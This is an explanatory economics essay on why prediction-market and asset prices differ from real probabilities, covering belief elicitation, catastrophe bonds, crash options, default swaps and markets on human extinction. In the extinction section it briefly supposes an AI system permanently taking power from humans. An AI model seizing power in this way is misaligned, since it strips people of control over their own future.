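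Suppose a geologist thinks there is a 50% chance that a well contains oil, but owns so much of the well that a prize would be worth only a third as much to them if there is oil. An interviewer offers the geologist either a prize if there is oil or a chance of the same prize that doesn't depend on the oil, and adjusts that chance until the geologist doesn't care which to take. The first offer is worth 0.5 × 1/3, or one sixth, of the prize's normal value. In the second offer, the geologist could win whether or not there is oil, so the prize is worth an average of two thirds of its normal value. The two offers are equal when the chance in the second is 25%, because 0.25 × 2/3 is also one sixth, so the interviewer records 25% as the geologist's belief that there is oil.

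If the geologist had no other stake in the well, this lottery method would reveal their actual belief even if they disliked risk. Promissory notes, which pay a fixed sum if the event happens, and scoring rules can fail even when the expert has no other stake. Both pay different amounts depending on the outcome, so a risk-averse expert can misreport their belief to make the payments more even.

Kadane and Winkler get particularly extreme results for a market at equilibrium, and the point at which traders stop trading suggests why. Suppose a contract trades at 40 cents and two experts have traded as much as they want, one believing the chance is 70% and the other 20%. Each now values a small additional contract at exactly 40 cents, so if an interviewer paid them small sums for their private opinions, both would say "40%".

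In principle, the interviewer could correct the answer for financial stakes by asking to see the geologist's accounts and estimating how quickly an extra dollar loses value as the geologist gets richer. But there is no similar record of how much less Mr Smith would enjoy his money as a widower.

### When the bettor can change the outcome

The economist Jacques Drèze looked for the missing information in the behaviour of people who can influence an event. Baccelli takes from this work the example of an archer who bets on whether he will hit a target. The archer's influence seems at first to make his beliefs harder to infer. If he wins $100 for missing, he can miss on purpose, so we learn little about his skill from his willingness to take the bet. Economists call this *moral hazard*.

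But the archer's efforts also show which result he wants. Suppose a miss pays $50, a hit pays nothing, and aiming carefully takes no effort. If he aims at the target, he must prefer a hit with no money to a miss with $50. This is true no matter how good a shot he thinks he is, because he could have guaranteed himself the $50 by missing on purpose. If we raise the payment for a miss until he starts missing on purpose, we learn how many dollars a hit is worth to him.

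Suppose he switches to missing on purpose once a miss pays $50 if a hit pays nothing, and once a miss pays $70 if a hit pays $10. An extra $10 after a hit is worth as much to him as an extra $20 after a miss, so a dollar is worth half as much to him after a miss as after a hit. An observer could correct for this difference in bets too small to tempt him to miss, and work out how likely he thinks he is to hit when he tries.

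This solves the problem for archers but not for Mr Smith, who can't affect the operation, or for an economist forecasting a recession, who can't affect whether it happens. The method also requires the observer to know that the bettor has influence. Baccelli (2019) argues in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* that the bets of someone who can influence an event need not conflict with Savage's framework. Bets that fit the framework therefore don't prove that the bettor lacks influence.

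### Asking about impossible choices

The decision theorists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking people to rank imaginary situations as well as real bets. The imaginary situations come with stated probabilities, so the person's own beliefs about the event don't affect how they rank them.

The decision theorist might ask Mr Smith two such questions. If his wife were otherwise certain to die, what is the smallest chance of saving her that he would give up $100 for? If she were otherwise certain to live, what is the largest risk of her death he would accept for $100? Suppose he answers one in 10,000 and then one in 5,000. Then $100 is worth about twice as much to him if she lives, so k is a half. His real bets put the odds of failure at one to two. Dividing by k gives odds of one to one, so the decision theorist recovers his actual belief that the chance of failure is 50%.

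The method works only if his real and imagined choices agree about payments within a single state. If he would take a safe $50 over a coin toss for $100 in a real bet on his wife's death, he has to make the same choice in the imaginary case. The method also gives only a partial answer for the devastated husband. He would say that no amount of money would matter to him after her death, which shows that he might refuse to bet on failure even if he thought it likely, but his bets still don't reveal how likely he thinks it is.

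A larger difficulty is that nobody can offer Mr Smith these choices. He makes any real decision with one set of beliefs about the operation, but to answer the questions he has to compare situations in which his wife is certain to live with situations in which she is certain to die. Baccelli calls these impossible choices. If Mr Smith really could buy his wife a slightly safer operation, he would have some influence on the result, as the archer does. Small errors in his answers would also matter. If he said one in 5,000 to both questions, k would be 1, and the estimated chance of failure would drop from 50% to 33%.

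The 1997 paper that objected to Savage's treatment of death takes a similar approach, attaching hypothetical probabilities to states and even using hypothetical choices of those probabilities. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must go beyond actual choices in some way like this. The argument is very strong in the case of the husband who would enjoy money half as much, because a man with different beliefs would make exactly the same choices, so their choices can't be used to tell them apart. Baccelli notes that even critics accept this point.

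The argument is less conclusive for people whose bets break Savage's rules, because those bets reveal more. Some theorists have found weaker rules that still yield a probability in some cases. Baccelli responds with the example of someone who values money normally in one state, dislikes it in a second, is cautious about it in a third, and is averse to it in a different way in a fourth. No known version of Savage's theorem gives this person a probability, but Baccelli only conjectures that none could.

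The product of probability and utility is enough to predict much of what Mr Smith will do, including which bets he will accept, so many economists would say that they don't need to separate beliefs from values. That works for someone who wants to trade with him, but it doesn't help Mrs Smith decide whether to have the operation.

### Recovering information instead of beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a way to give someone like Mrs Smith most of what she needs without measuring her husband's beliefs. People usually consult an expert to find out what the expert has learned. Hanson's lottery-insurance game is meant to extract that knowledge by having participants trade insurance before they learn it.

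In a simplified version, everyone starts from the hospital's record of 80% success. Before Mr Smith sees his wife's scan, he can buy and sell insurance at those odds, which moves money between the outcome where she lives and the one where she dies. He trades until he no longer wants to bet either way at 80%. At that point the insurance has offset the effect on his bets of both his grief and any private disagreement with the hospital's record.

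He then sees the scan, whose findings are twice as likely if the operation will succeed as if it will fail. The odds in his bets double from 4:1 to 8:1, which implies an 89% chance of success. The decision theorist pays him in lottery tickets, each adding the same chance of winning a fixed prize, so his dislike of risk doesn't distort the result.

The 89% may not be what Mr Smith believes. If he privately put the chance at 50% before the scan, he now puts it at 67%. Someone who trusted the hospital's record would put it at 89% after seeing the scan. If Mr Smith's doubts were only pessimism, 89% is the better number for his wife to use. But if they came from years of performing the operation, the insurance has cancelled out valuable knowledge, because he had it before he started trading.

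The game also requires a starting probability that everyone knows and accepts, and enough insurance to offset the effect of the event. No amount would be enough for the devastated husband, because no transfer of money between the two states would make a dollar worth anything to him if his wife died.

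## How large is the gap where it can be measured?

Researchers can't separate someone's belief from the value they place on money using bets alone, but they can with an outside estimate of the probability. If they know how often hurricanes or market crashes happen, they can use that rate as p and work out what k would explain the price. The result is rough, because k also includes the effect of anything else that moves the price, such as a shortage of investors or exaggerated fear.

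### Catastrophe bonds

A *catastrophe bond* lets an insurer pass the risk of a disaster to investors. Suppose an insurer worried about Florida hurricanes sells $100 million of these bonds. The money goes into safe short-term assets. Investors receive the interest on those assets plus a *spread*, a yearly fee the insurer pays them for bearing the risk. They get their $100 million back if no qualifying disaster happens before the bond ends. Otherwise, some or all of the money goes to the insurer.

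Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) puts the value of outstanding catastrophe bonds at $65.6 billion. Of the bonds sold that quarter, 81% by value have payouts that depend on the insurer's own losses. Most of the others depend on the losses of the whole insurance industry, and about 3% depend on physical measurements of the disaster.

Modellers estimate each bond's *expected loss*, the share of their money that investors would lose in an average year. The bonds sold in the second quarter of 2026 had an average spread of 6.63% and an average expected loss of about 2.89%, so the spread was 2.3 times the expected loss. If every disaster wiped out investors' whole stake, the spread would imply a 6.6% yearly chance of disaster, compared with a modelled chance of 2.9%, and k would be about 2.4.

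The value of money to the general public explains very little of this. Even if a hurricane cut the whole country's consumption by 1%, the spread would be only about 2.95% with γ = 2.

A shortage of capital explains more. Spreads averaged 4.8 times expected loss in the second quarter of 2023. The ratio fell to 3.1 two years later and to 2.3 in 2026, and Artemis found that it had fallen for both rare and common disasters. A dollar after a Florida hurricane was probably not worth twice as much in 2023 as in 2026, but the number of investors willing to take the risk can change that quickly. Spreads also widened after Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, and an investment specialist told GARP (2025), an association of risk managers, that the wider spreads brought in more investors.

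The explanations based on limited capital and on the value of money overlap. Bonds that covered only US disasters made up 81% of sales in the second quarter of 2026, so a fund that specialises in them could lose on many at once. Its managers may value a dollar highly after a big storm even if the rest of the country doesn't. If other investors are slow to enter the market, the price reflects the specialists' k.

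Plentiful capital hasn't closed the gap completely. According to a Lane Financial analysis cited by Artemis, spreads for a given expected loss were at or below their lowest level in 25 years at the end of 2025. They were still 2.13 times expected loss. Some of the remaining gap may be payment for the work of analysing the bonds, or for the risk that the models are wrong.

Model error matters most for rare disasters. The safest bond of the quarter had an expected loss of 0.13%, equivalent to losing everything once in about 770 years. An investor who suspects that the true figure is half a percentage point higher would put the expected loss almost five times as high. The same doubt hardly affects the riskiest bond, which had an expected loss of 13.09% and paid 26%, about twice its expected loss. Some of the safest bonds paid more than ten times their expected loss. These high ratios may simply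 reflect investors' distrust of the model. Treating the whole ratio as k would imply that money becomes extraordinarily valuable after rare storms.

### Stock market crashes

A *put option* gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price, so it pays off if the market price falls below that level. A pair of puts can work almost like an event contract. Suppose a stock index stands at 100. Someone who buys a put at 80 and sells one at 79 receives a dollar if the index ends at 79 or lower, and nothing if it ends at 80 or higher. The cost of the pair, corrected for interest, is the risk-neutral probability of a 20% fall.

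Elm Wealth's *How Likely is a Stock Market Crash?* (2025) used options to estimate the chance that the American stock market would fall by at least 30% at some point in the following twelve months. The unadjusted estimate was 14%. Over the past century, falls that large followed 7% of starting dates, which would mean a k of about 2.2.

Elm Wealth, an asset manager, also estimated the real-world probability, at 8%. This is close to the historical rate but doesn't confirm it, because the firm got 8% by assuming that shares would rise by 4.5% and by cutting the volatility implied by options by a tenth. It describes that cut as "a bit fuzzy". The historical rate is uncertain too, since it comes from only about ten separate episodes.

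Martin and Shi (2025) dealt with the shortage of crashes by studying individual companies in *Forecasting Crashes with a Smile*. Every month from 1996 to 2022, they calculated option-implied crash probabilities for the members of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and checked what happened to each share. Their data cover 1,044 companies. The last column of the table below gives the k that would account for the whole gap.

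| Loss on the share | Period | How often it happened | Option-implied probability | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | 1 month | 9.6% | 13.6% | 1.5 |
| Over 20% | 1 month | 2.1% | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| Over 10% | 12 months | 23.8% | 34.1% | 1.7 |
| Over 20% | 12 months | 15.2% | 23.6% | 1.7 |
| Over 30% | 12 months | 9.3% | 16.7% | 2.0 |

One company's shares often crash when other shares are falling too, even though the crash itself doesn't make the whole country poorer. Martin and Shi use Apple as an example. If Apple crashes only when the whole market does, a contract on its crash pays out when investors most need money, so the contract's price overstates the probability of a crash. The price understates that probability if Apple crashes only when the market doesn't.

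Martin and Shi tested whether this effect was large enough to explain the gap. They imagined an investor with γ = 2 and all their wealth in the S&P 500. A dollar is worth 1.56 times as much to this investor if the index falls by 20%, and about twice as much if it falls by 30%. Options don't show how often each share falls together with the index, so they assumed that a share does badly exactly when the index does. This assumption gives the lowest probability that fits the option prices.

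For a loss of over 20% in one month, the corrected probability averaged 2.2%, almost the same as the actual rate of 2.1%. Over twelve months it averaged 12.3%, which is below the actual 15.2% but closer than the uncorrected 23.6%. The corrected probabilities also tracked differences between shares and between months better. When the corrected probability was one percentage point higher, crashes were about 1.05 points more frequent, compared with 0.7 points for the uncorrected one.

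This is the best evidence in any of these markets that the value of money causes much of the gap. Martin and Shi chose γ from forecasts for the index as a whole, rather than fitting it to the individual crashes. Their γ is also far below the 50 that Cochrane needed to explain share returns from consumption. A modest γ produces a large k because their investor's wealth rises and falls with the stock market, which moves much more than people's spending does. Someone with few shares would have a smaller k for the same crash.

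Other causes could still contribute. Elm Wealth points out that professional sellers of crash protection must hedge their own risk and charge for the cost. Buyers may also be too frightened. *Emotions and Subjective Crash Beliefs* (Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller, 2024) found that surveyed investors put the chance of a catastrophic crash much higher than its historical frequency, and that the excess was strongly associated with negative emotion.

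Elm Wealth calculated 14% from option prices before any correction, and the average answer in its own survey was about twice that, at 30%. The people who set option prices are therefore probably less pessimistic than survey respondents, though they could still be too pessimistic.

The gap also changes over time, so a k estimated in one period can be badly wrong in the next. Martin and Shi found that option-implied probabilities are most exaggerated when the market is in crisis, a pattern they call "crying wolf". They also fitted statistical models to recent data to combine option prices with facts about each company. After the 2008 financial crisis, these models gave more weight to the uncorrected probabilities, because extremely high probabilities had just proved right, and the models' later forecasts were less accurate.

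### A US government default

A *credit default swap* is insurance against a borrower failing to pay its debts. The buyer pays a yearly premium. If the borrower defaults, the seller pays the difference between the face value of the borrower's bonds and what they are then worth. Swaps on US government debt attract the most interest when the government nears its legal borrowing limit and might miss a payment because Congress hasn't raised the limit.

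*What does the CDS market imply for a U.S. default?* (Benzoni, Cabanilla and colleagues, 2023) calculates the implied probability of default during the 2023 dispute. On 1 May, a year's protection cost 1.77% of the amount insured. The buyer could settle with the cheapest eligible bond, which was selling for about 55 cents per dollar of face value, so protection would have paid about 45 cents per dollar insured if the government defaulted. Dividing 1.77 by 45 gives a probability of roughly 4%.

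The premium alone would have been misleading. In 2023 it was two to three times as high as in the disputes of 2011 and 2013, but the implied probability peaked at 6% in 2011 and 4% in 2013. The premium was higher in 2023 mainly because rising interest rates had made old bonds cheap, which increased the payout.

We can't calculate k from these figures, because the government didn't default in any of these disputes and nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a default was. Benzoni and colleagues say the real probability was likely lower than the implied one, since a default would hurt other investments at the same time and sellers would want extra payment for that risk.

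Changes in the implied probability are more informative. *The 2025 U.S. Debt Limit through the Lens of Financial Markets* (Benzoni and Wernick, 2025) found that the probability fell from 1% to 0.35% the day after one party won both the presidency and the Senate in the 2024 election, which made a deadlock less likely.

Most contracts on a US default pay in euros because, as Quartz explains, anyone betting against the American government would also be wary of holding dollars. The choice of currency changes the implied probability, by the same rule as with the dollars and francs. Suppose euro contracts imply a 4% chance of default, and traders expect the dollar to lose a fifth of its value against the euro in a default. A euro would then be worth 1.25 times as many dollars after a default, so dollar contracts would imply a chance of about 3.2%.

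By the same reasoning, an observer can compare the prices of two versions of a contract to estimate how far traders fear a currency will fall. Suppose insurance against an Italian default costs 1% a year when it pays in dollars and 0.8% when it pays in euros, and both versions cover the same event and the same share of the loss. The euro version is cheaper because traders expect a default to weaken the euro, which would make a payout in euros worth less. The ratio of the premiums implies that the euro would lose about 20% against the dollar in a default.

 

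That 20% is also a risk-neutral figure, as *Breakup and Default Risks in the Eurozone* (2022) notes when it uses the same comparison. This means the 20% gives extra weight to the defaults in which money would be most valuable.

*Sovereign Credit Risk and Exchange Rates* (Augustin, Chernov and Song, 2018) estimates how far the default risk implied by insurance premiums exceeds the real risk. It fits a model to exchange rates and to the dollar and euro premiums for insurance against default by countries that use the euro. The implied risk was about twice the real risk on average, and the ratio varied between 1 and 6 over the period studied.

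Their results for the currency are much more extreme. They put the real chance that the euro would drop within a week if a country defaulted at 5%, and the risk-neutral chance at 77%. They conclude that a default that brings down the currency would come in the worst economic conditions, when investors value money most. But for the value of money to explain the whole gap, a dollar would have to be worth about 64 times as much in a default with a drop as in one without. With γ at 2, consumption would have to be one-eighth as high.

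The 5% is a more likely source of error. Governments in the data hardly ever defaulted, so Augustin and colleagues also treated extreme jumps in the difference between the two premiums as signs of default. With so few events, a few more currency drops would have changed the estimate a lot.

In most weeks of 2022 nobody traded a contract in the American market, and the busiest week of 2023 had only 178. Benzoni and colleagues say that the prices probably reflect a small group of specialists. They also mention research suggesting that banks buy this kind of insurance partly to meet capital rules, which could raise the premium even if fear of a default had not grown. Their calculation also assumes that the sellers could still pay after the US government defaulted.

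### One bitcoin against a million dollars

In March 2023 James Medlock, a pseudonymous Twitter user, offered to bet anyone $1 million that the US would not enter hyperinflation, in which prices rise so fast that money loses nearly all its value. If prices rose a thousandfold, the $1 million Medlock owed would buy only what $1,000 had bought before. Medlock told Quartz that this was the joke, because it made the bet impossible to lose in any way that mattered. With that rise in prices, someone taking the other side would have to be more than 99.9% sure of hyperinflation to expect a gain in purchasing power.

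Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, accepted the next day but changed the stakes. In the messages that Flux reproduces, he proposed that Medlock put up one bitcoin, then worth about $26,000, against his own $1 million. The bet would run for 90 days, and Srinivasan would win if a bitcoin was worth $1 million at the end. He also wanted a custodian who could still settle the bet if the dollar collapsed.

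With bitcoin, the person betting on hyperinflation could win something of value. If a bitcoin kept its purchasing power while the dollar became worthless, Srinivasan stood to gain what $26,000 had bought in March. To justify staking $26,000 against one bitcoin, he would have needed to think hyperinflation only 50% likely, but the stakes he actually offered required him to be about 97.5% sure.

Even that figure depends on what he thought would happen to bitcoin. If he expected it to buy ten times as much after hyperinflation, 79% would have been enough. Quartz reports that the economics writer Noah Smith said hyperinflation might wipe out bitcoin's value too. In that case, no probability would have justified the bet.

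The stakes are also poor evidence of his beliefs because buying bitcoin would have been a better way to profit if he was right. He could have bought about 38 bitcoins with his million dollars and kept them whether or not hyperinflation came. Winning the bet would have brought him only one bitcoin and returned his million dollars, by then nearly worthless. He presumably wanted something besides the winnings, such as attention for his warning. Smith, who had known him for years, describes him in the Noahpinion post *In which Balaji gives away at least a million dollars* as a man of deeply held beliefs.

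Hyperinflation didn't come, and the two settled before the 90 days were up. The Block reports that Srinivasan paid Medlock $500,000 and split another $1 million between the charity GiveDirectly and Chaincode Labs, a bitcoin research centre. The bet shows that people can bet on the collapse of a currency if they find a stake that might survive it. But a single bet between two people, with nobody competing to offer better odds, isn't enough to estimate the usual gap between price and probability.

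### Events without precedent

Several of these estimates put the implied probability at about twice the real one, but halving a contract's price won't always correct for the gap, because k depends on how an event affects the people who trade on it. Hurricanes, market crashes and defaults leave many of them poorer, whereas an AI-driven boom could make them richer. If it did, halving the price of a contract on such a boom would move the estimate in the wrong direction.

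It would also be impossible to check the answer. Martin and Shi could compare option prices with thousands of monthly outcomes, and catastrophe modellers have records of past storms, but nobody has a comparable record for human extinction or transformative AI. If a contract on one of them looked expensive, nobody could tell whether traders thought the event likely, expected to need the money, or were charging extra because they didn't know the probability. The high spreads on the rarest catastrophe bonds suggest that this extra charge can be a large part of the price.

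All these markets also rely on someone outside the disaster who can pay. An insurer in Florida can raise money from investors in Zurich because a Florida hurricane doesn't threaten their homes or jobs. A global catastrophe would leave few such investors, so if survivors still had uses for money, k could be much higher than in any of these markets.

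## What does a market on human extinction price?

If humans go extinct, no one is left to spend a dollar, so k is zero and a YES contract is worthless whether traders put the chance of extinction at 1% or 99%.

This is exact only for a contract on extinction itself. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper on the incentive to prevent extinction, notes that people often use "existential risk" to mean extinction risk, although the term also covers disasters that permanently ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone. One example is an AI system permanently taking power from humans. A contract that covered such a takeover could be worth something, because some people would be alive to collect on it.

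### Why YES might still trade above zero

YES has no resale value if all traders reason backward from the contract's end date. If the contract ends in 2040, YES is worthless to whoever holds it on the last day, so nobody who understands this will buy it the day before, and nobody who expects that will buy it the day before that. Someone might still pay 2 cents for YES, hoping to sell it for 5 cents after frightening news, but a positive price requires buyers who haven't thought this through or who expect to find such buyers later.

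Anyone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and applies the usual rule will mistakenly think YES is a bargain at 5 cents. Traders who know better can buy NO at 95 cents, but in December 2026 that would mean tying up their money for fourteen years to earn 5 cents, a return of less than 0.4% a year. Because the return is so low, the mispricing can last for years. Gebele and Matthes add that holders of near-certain contracts may need their cash sooner, and that the platform might fail.

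Loosely written rules can make a YES share worth something. If the exchange paid out once extinction looked unavoidable, or once 99% of people had died, some winners would have time to use the money.

If two friends bet on extinction and pay afterwards, the one betting against it can't lose. As a commenter on Joshua Fox's post *Bets on an Extreme Future* wrote, people who bet against their own death won't be there to lose. On an exchange, however, the buyer of NO pays 95 cents now and gives up whatever that money would have bought in the time left. Loan bets, in which the sceptic pays first, rely on this difference in timing.

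### Why NO is an ordinary bond

A NO share pays a dollar in every future in which anyone can spend one. A government bond that repays a dollar in 2040 does the same, if the government is sure to honour it. The two should therefore be worth the same, however likely extinction is.

Suppose a dollar in 2040 would be worth 80 cents today to people who were certain that humanity would survive. Suppose also that traders put the chance of a large earthquake in California by 2040 at 30%, and that the earthquake has no connection with extinction or with the value of money. Claims that each pay a dollar in 2040 would then be worth these amounts today:

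| Chance of extinction by 2040 | Bond | Extinction NO | Extinction YES | Earthquake YES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72 cents | 72 cents | 0 | 21.6 cents |
| 50% | 40 cents | 40 cents | 0 | 12 cents |

When the chance of extinction rises from 10% to 50%, the bond becomes much cheaper compared with a dollar today. But NO still costs the same as the bond, YES is still worthless, and the earthquake contract still costs 30% of the bond's price, so someone who compared these claims only with each other wouldn't notice the change.

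Andrews and Farboodi derive the general rule. Economists usually assume that the discount factor m is above zero in every state, because a contract that costs nothing and sometimes pays a dollar would be an arbitrage. YES on extinction is such a contract, but nobody gains from owning it. Andrews and Farboodi therefore allow m to be zero in some states. For two assets, A and B, that pay on the same date, they find that

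price of A ÷ price of B = expected value of (m × payoff of A), given m > 0 ÷ expected value of (m × payoff of B), given m > 0

States in which m is zero add nothing to either price. Each price is therefore the chance that m is above zero, multiplied by the average of m × payoff over the remaining states. That chance is the same for both assets, so it cancels when we divide one price by the other.

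In the table, the bond's price is 0.9 × 80 cents and the earthquake contract's is 0.9 × 80 × 0.3 cents. Dividing one price by the other cancels the 0.9, as it would any other chance of survival. If such a ratio moves, traders must have changed their minds about the futures in which money still has value. Andrews and Farboodi use this as a test when they study bond prices around AI releases.

The same rule applies to a future in which everyone can have as much of everything as they like. An extra dollar would be useless there too, so m would again be zero, and these prices couldn't distinguish extinction from limitless abundance.

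Extinction risk lowers how much people will pay today for a dollar at a later date. *The Paradox of Doom* builds on a model in which the risk of death alone makes people value the future less, by a constant proportion each year. The risk of extinction has the same effect. A 1% annual risk makes a dollar in ten years worth about 10% less today. Interest rates are therefore better evidence of extinction risk than a market on extinction, although many other things affect them.

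An exchange that keeps the prices of YES and NO adding up to a dollar hides some of the effect of extinction on what the contracts are worth. If the chance of extinction by 2040 is 50%, YES and NO are together worth 40 cents, so nobody would pay a dollar to create the pair unless someone else overpaid for YES. If a mistaken buyer paid 60 cents for YES, its price would match that of YES on an event everyone knew couldn't happen by 2040. In both cases, the 60 cents would be the difference in value between a dollar now and a dollar promised for 2040.

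### The same problem with shares

Shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Peter Berezin of BCA Research, an investment research firm, put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war within a year at 10%. He still advised investors to "stay bullish on stocks". According to the economist Willem Buiter (2022), Berezin reasoned that such a war would make every other asset worthless too, so investors should own whatever will rise if there is no war. A post on the economics site Econlib (2017) had made a similar point during tensions with North Korea, which was that share prices are relative prices, and a disaster that destroys everything is no obvious reason for one asset to fall against another.

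Buiter agreed that nobody can hedge against the apocalypse, but suspected an "apocalypse-denial bubble". In the version of his column that the Oman Observer printed, he worried that markets underestimate both the likelihood of nuclear war and the damage it would do to profits. He added that even the safest government debt would default.

Berezin's and Buiter's positions are compatible. A 10% chance that everything becomes worthless should make both shares and bonds about 10% cheaper compared with goods that people can enjoy today. Berezin advises on choosing between shares and other assets, whose prices would all fall together, while Buiter is concerned that those prices haven't fallen.

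Investors who fear the end of the world also have little reason to act on that fear. Burdekin and Siklos (2022), in *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, point out that short selling, a bet that a share will fall, may not pay off if the outcome is near-total obliteration. The economist Alex Tabarrok argued on the blog Marginal Revolution (2017) that spending everything beforehand is a poor strategy too, because each extra purchase brings less enjoyment than the last and a false alarm would be ruinous.

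Suppose someone with log utility has $100,000 to divide between two equal halves of their remaining life, and savings earn no interest. If they are sure to live through both, they should spend $50,000 in each. If there is a 10% chance that the world ends at the halfway point, they should spend about $52,600 in the first half, which is only 5% more.

### How extinction risk distorts other contracts

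The earthquake contract kept its price relative to the bond because the earthquake was unrelated to extinction. Many events that people want to forecast are related to it, including wars, AI treaties and the arrival of new kinds of AI. The price of a contract on one of these events reflects the chance of the event given that someone survives to collect.

Fox's post describes a bet of this kind with Robin Hanson. Hanson wins if the first AI to control more computing power than humans is closely based on emulations of human brains, and Fox wins if it isn't. The loser pays whatever $3,000 invested in a fund like the S&P 500 is worth by then. They agreed to cancel the bet if its terms no longer make much sense, and extinction would cancel it regardless of the terms.

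Suppose a trader thinks that each kind of AI has a 50% chance of coming first. The trader also expects people to survive 90% of the time if emulations come first, but only 60% of the time otherwise. Out of 100 possible futures:

| | Futures | Futures with someone left to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Emulations come first | 50 | 45 |
| Other AI comes first | 50 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 75 |

If money is equally useful to survivors in both cases, a contract on emulations is worth 45 ÷ 75, or 60 cents on the dollar. The trader would therefore want Hanson's side of an even bet despite considering both kinds of AI equally likely. Even someone who gave emulations only a 40% chance would consider the bet fair, because each side would win in 36 of the 100 futures.

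The general formula is

odds in the price = real odds × (chance of survival if the event happens ÷ chance of survival if it doesn't)

The fraction in brackets is k, here 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. Events that reduce the risk of extinction look more probable than they are, and events that increase it look less probable.

The distortion is small for most contracts that pay out soon. Suppose an AI treaty has a 20% chance of being signed, and the chance of extinction before the payout is 1% with the treaty and 3% without it. A contract that pays $1 if the treaty is signed would trade at 20.3 cents. A ten-year contract with the same chance of signing but extinction risks of 5% and 30% would trade at 25.3 cents.

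Extinction makes a payout less valuable only if it comes before the winners spend the money. A contract on whether a company builds a dangerous AI system in 2027 might pay out in January 2028. If any disaster would come in 2035, the winners would have seven years to spend their winnings.

Someone who somehow knew that emulations had a 50% chance could infer from the price of 60 cents that survival was 1.5 times as likely with emulations as without. That fits survival chances of 90% and 60%, but also 60% and 40%, or 3% and 2%. So the price can show which path traders think is safer, but not how safe they think either path is.

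### Disasters that leave survivors

Tabarrok thought that an information market could estimate the chance of nuclear war, even if share prices couldn't. That is more plausible for a war that most people survive than for extinction, but the price would be very hard to interpret.

Whether a catastrophe contract is worth buying depends on the chance that the trader survives, the chance that the exchange still pays, and how useful the money would be. Multiplying these gives a rough k. Suppose traders put the chance of nuclear war at 10%, the war would halve survivors' consumption without changing what a dollar buys, and γ is 2. Each dollar would then be worth four times as much to a survivor.

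| Trader's chance of surviving the war | Chance that the exchange pays | k | Price of YES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 3.24 | 26 cents |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 10 cents |
| 10% | 10% | 0.04 | 0.4 cents |

In the middle row, the price matches the probability only because the errors happen to cancel. A price of 0.4 cents could mean either that traders think war is very unlikely or that they expect it to leave almost nobody to pay or be paid. If the war made dollars worthless, k would be zero even with millions of survivors. Traders who care about their heirs would have a higher k, because the money could still help someone after they die.

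The Cuban Missile Crisis is the best test of whether investors price this kind of risk. On 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba. The American stock market fell by 2.63% the next day. Finer (2021), in *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?*, compared firms headquartered in the ten most populous urban areas, which were more likely targets, with firms elsewhere. Shares in the big-city firms fell by an extra 0.73 percentage points, after adjusting for industry and usual sensitivity to the market. Among larger firms, the gap was 0.99 points. The gap narrowed as the crisis ended.

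If investors had feared only extinction, they would have had no reason to prefer a firm in a small town to one in New York. The gap suggests they were thinking about a war in which some firms would survive and their owners could still claim the profits. Surveys support this, since in 1963 most Americans believed the country could recover from a nuclear war.

The size of the overall fall is harder to interpret. Burdekin and Siklos note that the market had fallen further on several days earlier that year, and Finer puts the fall on 28 May at 6.95%. Investors may also have feared something milder than nuclear war. The Econlib post suggests that investors in such cases could fear a new cold war that damages trade.

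Finer used opinion polls and the record of earlier crises to estimate that people gave such a crisis a 9% chance of ending in nuclear war. In Finer's model, the market's small reaction fits that figure only if investors were not very risk averse: γ would have to be 2 if they expected war to halve survivors' consumption, or 1.41 if they expected a 90% drop. Similar models of disaster risk typically need a γ of 3 or more to explain ordinary share returns. Finer concludes that investors may have underreacted, may have been less risk averse than economists assume, or may not have shared the beliefs in the polls. As with Mr Smith's bets on his wife's operation, we can't tell from the prices alone whether p or k was low.

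Some catastrophes would kill everyone slowly. Suppose an event would leave humanity five years to live, and a trader has $400,000 in savings and earns $40,000 a year. The trader could spend $120,000 a year over those five years, compared with $50,000 a year if they had forty years ahead. Under log utility, k is 50 ÷ 120, or about 0.42. Even if everyone spent down their savings and prices doubled, k would stay the same as long as the trader's wages didn't change in dollars, because each dollar would buy half as much but each purchase would matter twice as much. With this k, a contract on an event with a 10% chance would trade at about 4.4 cents if it paid out immediately, and for less if the payout came later.

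A disaster could also destroy the exchange. Finer doubts that option prices could have revealed the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, because the war might have destroyed New York and Chicago and left nobody to honour the contracts. Buyers who expect this will pay less for protection, and the lower price makes the disaster look less likely.

A discussion on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias shows how far such estimates can diverge. According to the blog, the economists Pindyck and Wang used financial prices to estimate the risk of economic catastrophe, and those prices implied a one in a hundred trillion chance of a shock that would destroy at least 80% of capital. One commenter asked whether the true chance might be much higher, since nobody would buy protection against a disaster that also ended property rights. Another had found an option that cost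 65 cents and would pay $124 if the S&P 500 fell by 90%, which suggests a risk-neutral chance of up to about half a percent. Quotes for such rarely traded options are unreliable, but the two figures differ by a factor of billions.

### Can markets correct mistakes about such risks?

Even if contracts could pay survivors reliably, traders might never learn the right price. Stuart Armstrong makes this objection in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*. People who overestimate the risk of catastrophe and bet on it gradually lose their money, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the catastrophe happens, and may lose nothing even then.

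Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and some traders sell insurance against it as if the chance were 0.2%. They charge a fifth of what they should, but they have a 60% chance of going fifty years without a claim. During that time they will look wiser than their competitors and have more money to trade with. If the disaster were extinction, their record would never show a loss, because no one would survive to make a claim.

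Hanson has proposed trading tickets to refuges. Before a disaster, the tickets' value would depend on the danger. Armstrong thinks this could make betting possible but wouldn't remove the bias, because people without a ticket would still suffer only if the disaster came.

Armstrong suggests betting instead on near misses, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving nuclear powers, or an accident in a biology laboratory. Traders survive such events, which happen often enough for them to learn from. If a certain kind of near miss has a 10% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one in fifty years is 99.5%. Traders who sold cheap insurance against it would almost certainly have to pay.

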